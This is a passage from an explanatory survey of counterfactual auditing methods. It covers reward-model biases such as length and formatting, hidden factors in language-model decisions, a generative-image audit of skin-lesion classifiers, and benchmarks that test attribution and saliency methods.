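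One example shows how a second rewrite can shrink the estimated effect of length. The original answer is a short, uncapitalised explanation of how the controls of shooting games evolved, with a reward of 0.117. GPT-4o made it longer, and the reward rose to 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened it again, the reward fell only to 0.147. Comparing the original with the longer version gives a length effect of 0.038, but comparing the two rewrites gives only 0.007. Much of the gain from the first rewrite probably came from tidier writing.

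Later work still finds a preference for length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrites to test four reward models and three language models acting as judges. The models preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues) also reports that problems with length persist in five high-quality reward models.

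These findings are compatible with RATE's smaller estimates. A model can prefer the longer version in 60% of pairs even if the average difference in reward is small, and the studies tested different models. "Length" can also refer to different edits. In a sample pair from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, so the edit adds information and technical terms as well as words. If the shortening rewrite removes that information and those terms, the changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, and RATE counts their effect as part of the effect of length.

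Some of those additions might improve the answer, and then a higher reward is not an error. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language models that judge texts, distinguishes accidental changes to the quality being judged from other unintended changes. It requires checks to keep both small relative to the intended change, since no check will eliminate them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore asked people to choose between the same rewritten versions, collecting three judgments for each of 100 pairs per attribute. Across all attributes, the models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. The language-model judges preferred flattering responses about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about 50%. For lists and other visible structure, the reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of cases, so a strong effect of structure may reflect what readers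 want.

### Two rewrites of the same original

A tester can also make both versions directly from the original text, instead of rewriting it and then reversing the change. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) do this to search for attributes that a reward model favors and a language-model judge disfavors. They make one version with the attribute and one without it. Their final tests use rewriters from three companies, because an effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from the way one rewriter edits.

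This arrangement also compares one rewrite with another, but if the original already has the attribute, the rewriter might leave the version meant to have it almost untouched, typos included, while tidying the other. RATE avoids this by asking for a change to the attribute in every rewrite. Neither arrangement corrects errors that depend on the direction of the edit, and three rewriters can share such errors. For example, all three might add facts when they lengthen an answer.

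The search found that Skywork-V2-8B, then first on a prominent ranking of reward models, often gave higher rewards to answers with three spaces between words. This result is particularly convincing because a few lines of code can insert the spaces without changing anything else. Adding invented details about events that never happened also raised the model's reward, by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred the version with these details in only 15.6% of comparisons.

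The effect of an edit can also depend on the prompts. Over a broad mixture of prompts, putting the answer in a list changed Skywork's reward by only 0.02 on average. When the prompts asked for how-to guides, it raised the reward by 2.30. An audit that reported only the average over the broad mixture would miss this strong preference for lists in how-to guides.

### Explanations trained on the results of edits

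He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use edits to train a language model that explains why one response scored higher than another. The explainer reads both responses and proposes specific reasons, such as "restates the original equation before solving it". Each reason then has to pass two tests:

1. ADD: another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, and the reward should rise.
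2. REMOVE: it removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response, and the reward should fall.

The explainer is Qwen3-4B, a small open model first trained on examples that GPT-4o wrote. It then generates several reasons for each of 4,000 pairs, and further training makes it favour reasons that passed both tests over those that did not. The table shows how often reasons passed both tests on 300 new pairs, with three reasons per pair.

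| Reward model | GPT-4o's reasons | Explainer before feedback | Explainer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 35.57% | 32.33% | 48.44% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 35.00% | 27.14% | 41.43% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.11% | 37.96% | 42.86% |

Training on the feedback clearly helped, but more than half of the reasons still failed at least one test. The tests are also lenient because they count any rise or fall, however small. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, independently of the other, a quarter of the reasons would pass both tests.

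He et al. rewrite each response only once and compare it with the original. Using both ADD and REMOVE gives some protection against off-target changes. If the rewriter always tidies the text and this raises the reward, a useless reason can pass ADD but will tend to fail REMOVE. The tests give no such protection if ADD makes responses longer, REMOVE makes them shorter, and the reward model gives longer responses higher rewards.

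The paper's own examples include an edit that changed more than intended. One reason given for preferring a response was that it clarifies the source of its information. To add this to the answer "FM system", the rewriter produced "According to the statement, FM systems." The reward rose from −1.820 to −0.621, but the edit had also changed the singular to the plural used in the question, even though the rewriter had been instructed not to fix mistakes.

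To check the edits, He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini rate their quality from 1 to 10. Mean scores were between 9.19 and 9.60. GPT-5-mini had also written the edits, so it was rating its own work. Even an independent judge cannot tell from the text alone whether the reward model reacts to a small change that the judge considers harmless. A second rewrite would measure that reaction directly.

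He and colleagues also used the explanations to identify superficial behaviours that the reward models favoured, such as padding and overly formal language. They then retrained the models on examples in which these behaviours did not make a response better. RM-Mistral-7B's score on a test of resistance to such behaviours rose from 70.22 to 78.70. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.22, so most of the gain did not depend on the explanations. On a second test of bias, the targeted data raised the score by 5.5 points and the ordinary data by 1.1.

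### Factors that language models do not mention

Many language models write out their reasoning before they make a decision, but edits can still be useful because the reasoning may rarely mention some factors that change the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such factors by testing seven language models on three tasks: choosing whom to interview for a job, approving loans and admitting students.

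A separate language model read 30 of the inputs for each task and suggested concepts that might matter, such as gender or writing style. For each concept, it produced one version of an application that promoted the concept and one that reduced or removed it. The test counts the applications that succeed in only one version. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applications, 60 succeed only in the formal version and 30 only in the informal one. Formality then raises the approval rate by 3 percentage points. McNemar's test, which checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance, gives

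(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

and a p-value of about 0.0016. With 50 concepts under test, the threshold is 0.05/50 = 0.001, so this effect would not count as significant.

The test allows for random changes in wording, which should flip decisions equally often in each direction. But an off-target change that usually accompanies one version can still produce a false result. Arcuschin and colleagues use a language model to screen for such changes rather than correcting for them. It rejects any concept whose versions differ in other ways, which removed 42% of the candidate concepts. Its ratings were within one point of human ratings in 80% of cases, so some faulty edits probably passed. The screening also leaves influential concepts untested if they are hard to change on their own.

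A concept counted as unmentioned if the reasoning mentioned it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. In the loan task, a formal tone raised the approval rate by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points in the two Gemma models. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion, and its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair with identical finances, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as acceptable in the other.

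All the unmentioned gender effects favoured women, and all the unmentioned race effects favoured the minority group. Several of these results come from different edits to the same concept, such as changing "Neil" to "Neila" or replacing pronouns, so they are not independent. Agreement between the edits is still useful evidence, because changing a first name and changing a pronoun are unlikely to introduce the same off-target change.

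To check the whole procedure, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed one model to favour or penalise certain concepts. The procedure found 85% of the biases they told the model to hide, and got the direction of each one right. It also correctly excluded every bias they told the model to state openly.

Some off-target changes are part of what the edit means, so a better rewriter cannot remove them. QwQ-32B chose candidates 4 percentage points more often when they spoke Spanish, although the job description listed no language requirement. A follow-up test suggested that the model was responding partly to ethnicity or culture, not only to the ability to speak another language. A second rewrite that deletes the mention of Spanish also deletes what it suggests about the candidate's background, so the difference between the two versions still includes both effects.

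## Counterfactual images in an audit of skin-lesion classifiers

The edits described so far each changed a property chosen in advance, such as tone or length, but a melanoma classifier might depend on something in the photograph that nobody suspects. To find such features, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) trained a generator to alter photographs of skin lesions until a classifier's output changed, and then asked dermatologists how the images differed. They published the work as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, after first releasing it as a preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*.

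### Two kinds of counterfactual

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for the results of both procedures. With the restaurant reviews, the tester chose a change, such as better service, and measured the output. In the lesion audit, the tester chose the output and wanted to learn the change:

- Planned edit: choose x′ and measure f(x′) − f(x).
- Search: choose an output y′ and find the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) = y′.

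Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell popularised the search for counterfactuals in 2017 as a way to tell people what would have needed to be different for an automated decision to be in their favour. For images, *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) adds that the change should be meaningful and visible, but as small as possible.

Under the lender's OR rule, the smallest change that gets the applicant approved is to clear both faults. A counterfactual search returns the pair, although occlusion gave each fault a score of zero. Under the AND rule, clearing either fault is enough, so a search that stops at its first answer returns one fault and misses the other. *DISSECT* (2021) reduces this problem by generating several counterfactuals for the same image. A search also gives no effect size, because the tester fixes the change in output beforehand.

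### Five classifiers and ten generators

DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces an academic classifier that was reported to perform as well as dermatologists. ModelDerm 2018 is an early version of a classifier that was later approved for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, imitates the winner of a 2020 competition but uses three neural networks instead of 90. None of the five performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, the only test set known not to overlap with their training data.

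Each classifier got two generators. One learned from 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying device that shows deeper layers of the skin, and the other from 889 ordinary clinical photographs. A generator receives a photograph and a target output t. Its training minimises a sum of three penalties:

penalty = unrealistic appearance + 3 × failure to recover the original + distance from the target

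A second network, the discriminator, supplies the first penalty by learning to tell generated images from real ones. The second penalty requires the generator to be able to turn an altered image back into the original. The third compares t with the classifier's output p for the altered image:

t ln(t/p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − p))

If the target is 0.95, an output of 0.10 costs 1.99 and an output of 0.90 only 0.02.

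DeGrave and colleagues chose the weight of 3 by eye, lowering it from the 100 that the method's inventors had recommended until they could see the alterations. How different two versions of a lesion look therefore depends on this weight as well as on the classifier.

DeGrave and colleagues also changed the discriminator so that it compares altered images with real images of all kinds. In the original method, it compared them with real images that had received a similar output from the classifier. This rewards the generator for copying anything common in those images, even if the classifier does not use it. To demonstrate the problem, they trained a classifier on images without a red dot, then added one to the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The original method altered the dot, but their version did not.

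The auditors conclude that every attribute that differs between two generated versions of an image matters to the classifier. That is too strong, because the check used one simple artefact and a generator can still change two attributes together, as they acknowledge for skin tone and lighting.

### Why the audit was not strictly black-box

Training to reduce the third penalty requires the classifier's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects its output. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt the classifiers in software that could calculate these gradients. ModelDerm's step for adjusting each image's brightness levels has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation. The rebuilt ModelDerm's outputs had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the original.

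The auditors extracted the weights of the two phone apps from the installation files, which was possible because the classifiers run on the phone. They had to leave out the classifiers of some other developers, who declined to share their weights. Because the search needed the weights, it was not a black-box test by the definition used here, although the later steps needed only outputs.

Estimating the gradients from outputs alone would take 150,529 queries per colour image of 224 by 224 pixels at every training step. A generator trained without the classifier avoids these queries. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) trains a diffusion model on medical images with class labels to produce a "normal" version of an abnormal image. A black-box tester could submit both versions to the classifier and compare the outputs. But such a generator changes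 whatever distinguishes the labelled classes in the data, so it could alter a red dot that the classifier ignores.

### What the dermatologists saw

For each photograph, the generator made a "benign" version with a target of 0.05 and a "malignant" version with a target of 0.95. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other rather than with the original. As with texts rewritten twice, any change the generator makes to every image should appear in both versions.

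DeGrave and colleagues kept a photograph only if its two versions fell on opposite sides of the decision threshold for all five classifiers and neither dermatologist rejected them for visible artefacts. They used 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs, which gave 960 pairs. The findings may not hold for photographs that the generators could not alter convincingly.

Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, judged which image in a pair looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference. They saw the pairs in random order and did not know which version was which. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take each reader about 24 hours. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. After that, they could choose from a list based on those descriptions or add to it. For the dermoscopic images alone, they recorded 45 kinds of difference,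 from atypical blood vessels to blurriness. The main advantage of a search is that nobody had to think of these attributes before generating the images.

The table shows some of the main findings.

| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Recognised sign |
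| Atypical pigment network | Towards malignant for three classifiers on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| Blue-white veil | Towards malignant, mainly for SIIM-ISIC | Recognised sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Direction depends on the classifier | Debatable, may indicate sun damage |
| Hair | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on clinical ones | Not an established sign |
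| Pinker surrounding skin | Direction depends on the classifier | Probably lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant on clinical images | Not an established sign |

A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. ModelDerm's exception may be due to its training, which included no dermoscopic images. The case for brown spots is stronger than the preprint suggested. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a dissertation with a revised account of the audit, DeGrave (2024) cites evidence that sun-damaged skin surrounds melanomas more often than benign moles.

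In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the dermatologists on the team, suggests that hair affected the classifiers' output because the training data may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. This would fit the clinical images where hair pushed the output towards malignant, but hair usually had the opposite effect on dermoscopic images.

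The pairs also helped explain individual mistakes. Scanoma misclassified one benign lesion as malignant partly because of its dark colour and atypical pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy themselves. Another false positive is harder to justify because it depended partly on the texture of the surrounding skin.

The readers could only record what they could see and put into words. DeGrave notes that classifiers can predict a patient's sex from photographs of the retina, which is difficult for eye doctors, so images may contain signals that people do not recognise. The generators also had limits. For example, they may rarely have changed the size of a lesion. An attribute's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores it.

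### Changes that mean nothing to a person

A search that only has to flip the classifier's output can succeed without changing anything a doctor would notice. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph by a weight of 0.005 or −0.005. If every number changes by one brightness step (1/255) in the direction that raises the output, the log-odds increase by 150,528 × (1/255) × 0.005, or about 3. This raises a probability of 0.18 to about 0.82, although the photograph looks the same.

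Images with such changes are called adversarial examples. They are faithful to the classifier, but they don't help a dermatologist understand it. In the lesion audit, the discriminator and the visual check made adversarial examples less likely.

Most recent methods use diffusion models instead, but this alone does not solve the problem. *DocVCE* (2025), a method for images of documents, reports that steering a diffusion model directly with a classifier's gradients generally produces adversarial examples, so it discards gradients that point in a very different direction from those of the diffusion model's own class predictions. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) passes the altered image through part of the diffusion process to remove fine patterns. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) first uses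 a heatmap method to choose the region to change. All three methods still need the classifier's gradients.

Filtering may remove a faint pattern that the classifier depends on. A realistic counterfactual image also doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, which used diffusion models to alter images of the retina, eye specialists could hardly tell the generated images from real ones, but this doesn't show that each visible change affected the classifier.

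### Confirming a finding with a planned edit

Even a realistic pair of counterfactual images shows only the combined effect of the differences between them. In one example, Scanoma's output was 0.08 for the benign version of a lesion and 0.94 for the malignant version, but the two versions differed in both the lesion's colour and the spots on the surrounding skin. The outputs do not show how much each difference contributed, or whether the spots would matter alone. Testing this requires changing only the spots in other photographs and running the classifier again. This is a planned counterfactual, and it needs only black-box access.

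DeGrave and colleagues ran such a test for pinkness, because software can change an image's colour without a generator. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images while keeping lightness separate. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's output and raised Scanoma's, as the generated pairs had suggested. This effect is undesirable because a different camera setting or lamp could produce a similar tint.

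The test also showed that how often an attribute differs within the pairs is a poor measure of its effect. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the largest average change in output was a fall of 0.17 for DeepDerm. The frequency also depends on how easily a generator can make a change and how easily a person can see it. The two readers usually agreed on the direction of an attribute's effect, but not on how often the attribute differed.

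DeGrave reports that in a similar test, three ways of changing brightness led to considerably different conclusions. The darker surrounding skin could therefore reflect skin tone, lighting or both. Either could harm patients with dark skin, because camera makers often tune exposure and colour for light skin.

The team had no reliable way to change most of the other attributes in isolation. Sometimes a tester can change the skin instead of the image. DeGrave describes an earlier study that compared a classifier's outputs before and after researchers drew on patients' skin with violet surgical ink. The classifier, which was approved for use in Europe, relied partly on the ink. A test for hair could compare photographs from before and after shaving. But shaving can also redden the skin, an off-target change that matters because redness influenced several of the classifiers.

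### Where the classifier responds, and to what

Before generating counterfactuals, DeGrave and colleagues tried heatmaps, which colour each part of an image according to its attribution. They used KernelSHAP and two gradient-based methods, Expected Gradients and Grad-CAM. KernelSHAP took 100,000 samples and about an hour per image. The heatmaps for the SIIM-ISIC classifier showed only that it might be responding to the lesion, and even this depended on the method. Counterfactual versions of the same lesions pointed to darker pigment, multiple colours, redness and a blue-white veil. DeGrave and colleagues report no blinded ratings of the heatmaps, so the comparison illustrates the difference between heatmaps and counterfactuals but does not measure it.

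The heatmaps were uninformative because these properties can occupy the same pixels. A high score in the middle of a lesion could come from its darkness, its redness or its pigment network, and the tint of a whole photograph has no single location. KernelSHAP also filled the hidden patches with the image's average colour, which is pink in a pink photograph, so hiding a patch would not have removed the tint.

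In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) likewise argue for altered images in medicine because the relevant information often lies in texture and structure. Su-In Lee, who co-led the lesion audit, says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that heatmaps are enough for many other uses. For instance, if a classifier responds to a ruler at the edge of a photograph, the location is enough to identify the cause.

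In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to three chest X-ray classifiers and compared the heatmaps with areas that radiologists had marked as abnormal. In some cases where the classifiers predicted the wrong condition, the heatmaps still highlighted abnormal areas more than chance would explain. A hospital reviewer who checks only whether the highlighted area is abnormal could therefore accept a wrong diagnosis.

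## Images with a planted cause: which methods find it

Comparing a heatmap with an area that radiologists marked shows whether the two agree, but not whether the classifier used that area. To test whether an attribution method finds the features a classifier uses, researchers need to know those features in advance. They can do this by planting a cause, which means altering the training images so that a classifier has to use a chosen feature to be accurate. They then test whether each method finds that feature.

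*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared pairs of models that were supposed to differ in how much they relied on a feature. Zhou, Booth and colleagues object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that a classifier can ignore a planted feature if something else in the image predicts the label equally well. They tested this on another benchmark, with dogs and birds on matching backgrounds. A network trained on it was accurate with the background alone, the animal alone or both, so there was no way to know which of them a correct heatmap should highlight.

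### Random labels and a watermark

Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by making the original content of the images useless. Suppose they want an X-ray classifier to depend on a watermark. They go through two steps:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. The original content can now predict the new labels with an accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5, that is no better than a coin toss.
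2. Alter the images according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image.

Any classifier that clearly beats the limit must be using the watermark. Each test set in the experiments had 200 images, and the chance of guessing at least 190 of the random labels correctly is below 10⁻⁴⁰.

Zhou and colleagues used ResNet-34 classifiers and Flickr photographs of similar bird species. They altered the photographs in five ways: blurring the edges, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a vertical stripe, adding noise to a stripe, and printing a watermark of "IMG" and four random digits somewhere inside a rectangle. Each alteration changes a known region. For the watermark, that region is the whole rectangle, because a classifier may also treat the absence of a watermark as evidence.

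A method's score is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls inside the region containing the planted cause. It should be close to 100%, since nothing outside the region predicts the label. A map of random numbers would score about the region's share of the image area.

Of 100 classifiers, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues applied five methods to these: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image. This version of SHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients, so LIME was the only one of the five that a black-box tester could have used. None of the methods was consistently close to 100%, and their success depended heavily on the type of alteration.

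The score is strict. If the planted region covers 10% of an image and each of its pixels gets nine times as much attribution as each pixel outside it, the region still receives only half of the total, although a person looking at the map would spot it immediately. A method with a mediocre score may therefore be useful to someone who inspects the map.

A more serious weakness is that the methods often found a watermark that was present but did worse on images where its absence decided the label. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIME can hide a watermark more easily than it can construct one. The same is true of any test that only covers or deletes parts of an image. A tester who already suspects the watermark can paste it into an unmarked image and run the classifier again, but LIME cannot determine what to paste.

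The experiments also varied how visible the alterations were, for example by printing the watermark in sizes from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP's score for watermarks rose with visibility, while the other combinations of method and alteration showed no consistent trend. The opposite trend would be more useful to most users, who need the most help with artefacts they can't easily see.

When r is above 0.5, the bird becomes informative again, so it is less obvious how much attribution the altered region should get. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values of accuracy as a guide. For example, at r = 0.7 a perfect classifier has an accuracy of 0.5 with no information, 1 with the altered region (with or without the rest of the image), and at most 0.7 with only the rest. The region's value is at least ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.7) = 0.4, and the rest gets at most ½(0.7 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.1. The region should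 therefore receive at least 80% of the attribution. SHAP's scores for the watermark fell as r rose, as they should, and the plain gradient stayed in the expected range for images that had a watermark. For the other alterations, even SHAP did not follow this pattern.

### Planting "a" and "the" in beer reviews

The same procedure works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, changed every article in the positive reviews to "the" and every article in the negative ones to "a", and trained classifiers that reached over 97% accuracy. They then examined attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each word. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs, so using the attention weights as an explanation would have missed the only words that predicted the labels.

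Rationale models, which select some of the words in a review and classify the review from those words alone, did much better. Most selected almost exactly the right articles. But when only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label, the models sometimes selected articles from the other half too, which could mislead a reader about what the classifier used.

Neither method is black-box. Zhou and colleagues did not try word deletion, which would probably work poorly with so many interchangeable articles. Changing every "the" to "a" would reveal the rule immediately, but the tester would first have to think of testing articles.

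### Birds that lose one part at a time

In the watermark experiments, LIME still had to grey out parts of the image, and the classifiers' training images contained no grey regions. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this problem in its reference measurements by using computer-generated images. Its data set contains 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, chosen from 2,592 possibilities. The software can render the same bird again without its beak, leaving no hole or patch.

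A bird without a beak would still be unusual input for a classifier trained only on complete birds, so Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five random parts from half of the training images. An incomplete bird may fit several species, so they trained the classifier to divide its probability equally among all species with the remaining parts. This also defines the correct output when information is missing, which was unclear when developers trained text classifiers on masked words.

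The benchmark gives three scores, each from 0 to 1. "Ranking" compares the order of the parts in the attribution map with their order by how far the logit falls when each is removed. A score of 0.5 means the two orders are uncorrelated, and 1 means they are identical. "Finding" combines several checks of whether the map marks the parts that matter and leaves out those that don't. One check is whether the prediction stays the same when only the marked parts remain. "Target" tests whether the map changes correctly when the tester asks about a different species that shares two parts with the bird. Random answers would score 0.5 on this test.

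The table shows each score averaged over three networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer), next to the results for the planted alterations. A dash means the researchers did not test or score the method.

| Method | Type | Planted alterations | Ranking | Finding | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Occlusion | Below SHAP | – | 0.89 | – |
| RISE | Occlusion | – | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
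| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Gradient | Below SHAP | – | – | – |
| Gradient × input | Gradient | – | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | – | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient | Below SHAP | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| SHAP (from gradients) | Shapley | 69% in 40% of the image | – | – | – |

LIME found the important parts about as well as integrated gradients, although it needs only the classifier's outputs. Hesse and colleagues treated its result as a yes-or-no map of important regions, so it has no scores for ranking and target, and their overall average counts these missing scores as zeros. LIME does produce a coefficient for each region, so its low overall score is due more to the yes-or-no treatment than to the method itself.

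RISE ranked the parts best on average, but the order of the methods changed from network to network, so a result from one network is a poor basis for choosing a method for another. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients ranked the parts slightly better than RISE (0.59 against 0.56), while on the vision transformer RISE was clearly ahead (0.79 against 0.65). Grad-CAM's target score was 0.93 on VGG16 but only 0.48 on the vision transformer, which is no better than chance.

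No method ranked the parts well. Even an average of 0.69 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.38. RISE's masks may be partly responsible, because they create dark patches, and the training images had missing parts but no such patches. The reference ranking also has a weakness. It comes from removing one part at a time, which is occlusion without the patch, so an occlusion test that used the renderer to remove parts would get a perfect score by definition, even if several parts were interchangeable.

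Interchangeable evidence is probably common in this data set. The 50 species were drawn at random from 2,592 combinations, so the chance that another species matches a bird in everything except its tail is only about one in seven, and it is lower for the other parts. The classifier can therefore usually identify the species from any four parts. The measured falls may then be small, and their order may depend on details of the network that have little to do with the species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their reference assumes a simplified model that treats each part individually.

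They also tested a counterfactual explanation method that swaps patches of a network's internal features between two pictures until the label changes. For birds seen from the same angle that differed in about four parts, an average of 2.75 of the proposed swaps paired different parts, such as replacing an eye with part of a neck.

### Scrambling the weights

A planted cause tests whether a method finds the right feature. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a weaker requirement, that an attribution map should change if the classifier does. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the new maps with the originals. In another version, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network to memorise them.

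The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it carries the gradient back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were scrambled. So did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier. They can look convincing because people expect the explanation to be at the edges of a bird.

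After the model's weights were scrambled, the signs of the integrated gradients attributions no longer matched the original ones, but the bird was still recognisable in the map. It stays recognisable because the formula multiplies by the difference between each pixel and its reference value. For a white digit on a black background, with a black reference, every background pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape remains visible.

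Adebayo and colleagues did not test any method that relies only on queries, but such methods are less prone to this failure. An occlusion score is the difference between two outputs, so the map changes if scrambling the weights changes those differences, and should stay the same if it doesn't. Guided backpropagation can ignore much of what the network computes because it alters the gradient during the backward pass, and occlusion has no comparable step.

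The protection is not complete. LIME's superpixels follow the edges in the photograph whatever the classifier does, so the outlines in its map remain when the network is scrambled. Software that stretches every map to the same range of colours can also make tiny random effects look as strong as real ones. A scrambled network may still react most to a large bright object because covering it changes the most pixels, and an occlusion map that highlights the object is then faithful to the scrambled network.

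For a similar reason, a map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomized is weaker evidence against a method than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that whether the map changes depends on the data. When each picture contained two objects and the task determined which one mattered, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both produced maps that highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. When a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both depend on the same area.

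The test is still used. All the methods compared in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) passed it on a small network, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of vision transformer, whose maps changed greatly after its weights were randomised. Passing does not show that a map is correct, however, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong feature.

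### A cause that nobody suspects

An engineer who inspects a hospital's classifier usually doesn't know where to look, unlike the researchers in the experiments with planted alterations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

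The researchers checked whether a classifier relied on the signal by adding it to test images that the classifier had placed in other classes and counting how many moved to the planted class. If more than 85% moved, they called the classifier spurious. If fewer than 10% moved for every signal and class, they called it normal. This check is a counterfactual edit and needs only the classifier's outputs. It works well because the researchers know what to add.

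They then compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity, on which 1 means identical and 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar. The table shows the results for the tag in the task of estimating age from hand X-rays. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious classifier on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
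| Normal classifier on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal classifiers on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the classifier used it. They also partly highlighted it when the classifier did not, which could lead an engineer to reject a sound classifier. Guided backpropagation came closest to the ideal map but was also the most likely to suggest wrongly that the classifier used the tag. This would make sense if the method mainly traces edges and the tag has sharp ones.

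A map of an untagged image cannot highlight the tag. For three of the methods, the spurious classifier's maps did differ from the normal classifier's, but this hardly helps an engineer who has only one classifier and doesn't know what a normal map would look like. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the signal was known.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without a warning about possible spurious signals, the median rating for a classifier that relied on such signals was 4 with no explanation and 3, the middle of the scale, with SmoothGrad. With a warning, the median was still 3 with SmoothGrad and fell to 2 only with TCAV, which requires the tester to name the concept in advance.

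By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious signals. The 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues also did not include occlusion, LIME or counterfactual images. Occlusion would face a similar obstacle, because covering parts of an untagged image never adds a tag. A counterfactual generator like the one in the lesion audit could add one if its training images contained tags.

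### Features that help without predicting anything

All these benchmarks assume that people agree on which feature a correct method should highlight, but people disagree about suppressor variables. A suppressor has no statistical relation to the label but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) builds on a simple case that Haufe and colleagues described in 2014. Suppose a patient is ill (z = 1) or healthy (z = −1). One sensor records the illness plus electrical interference, x₁ = z + η, and another records only the interference, x₂ = η. The classifier calculates f = x₁ − x₂ = z, so it is always right.

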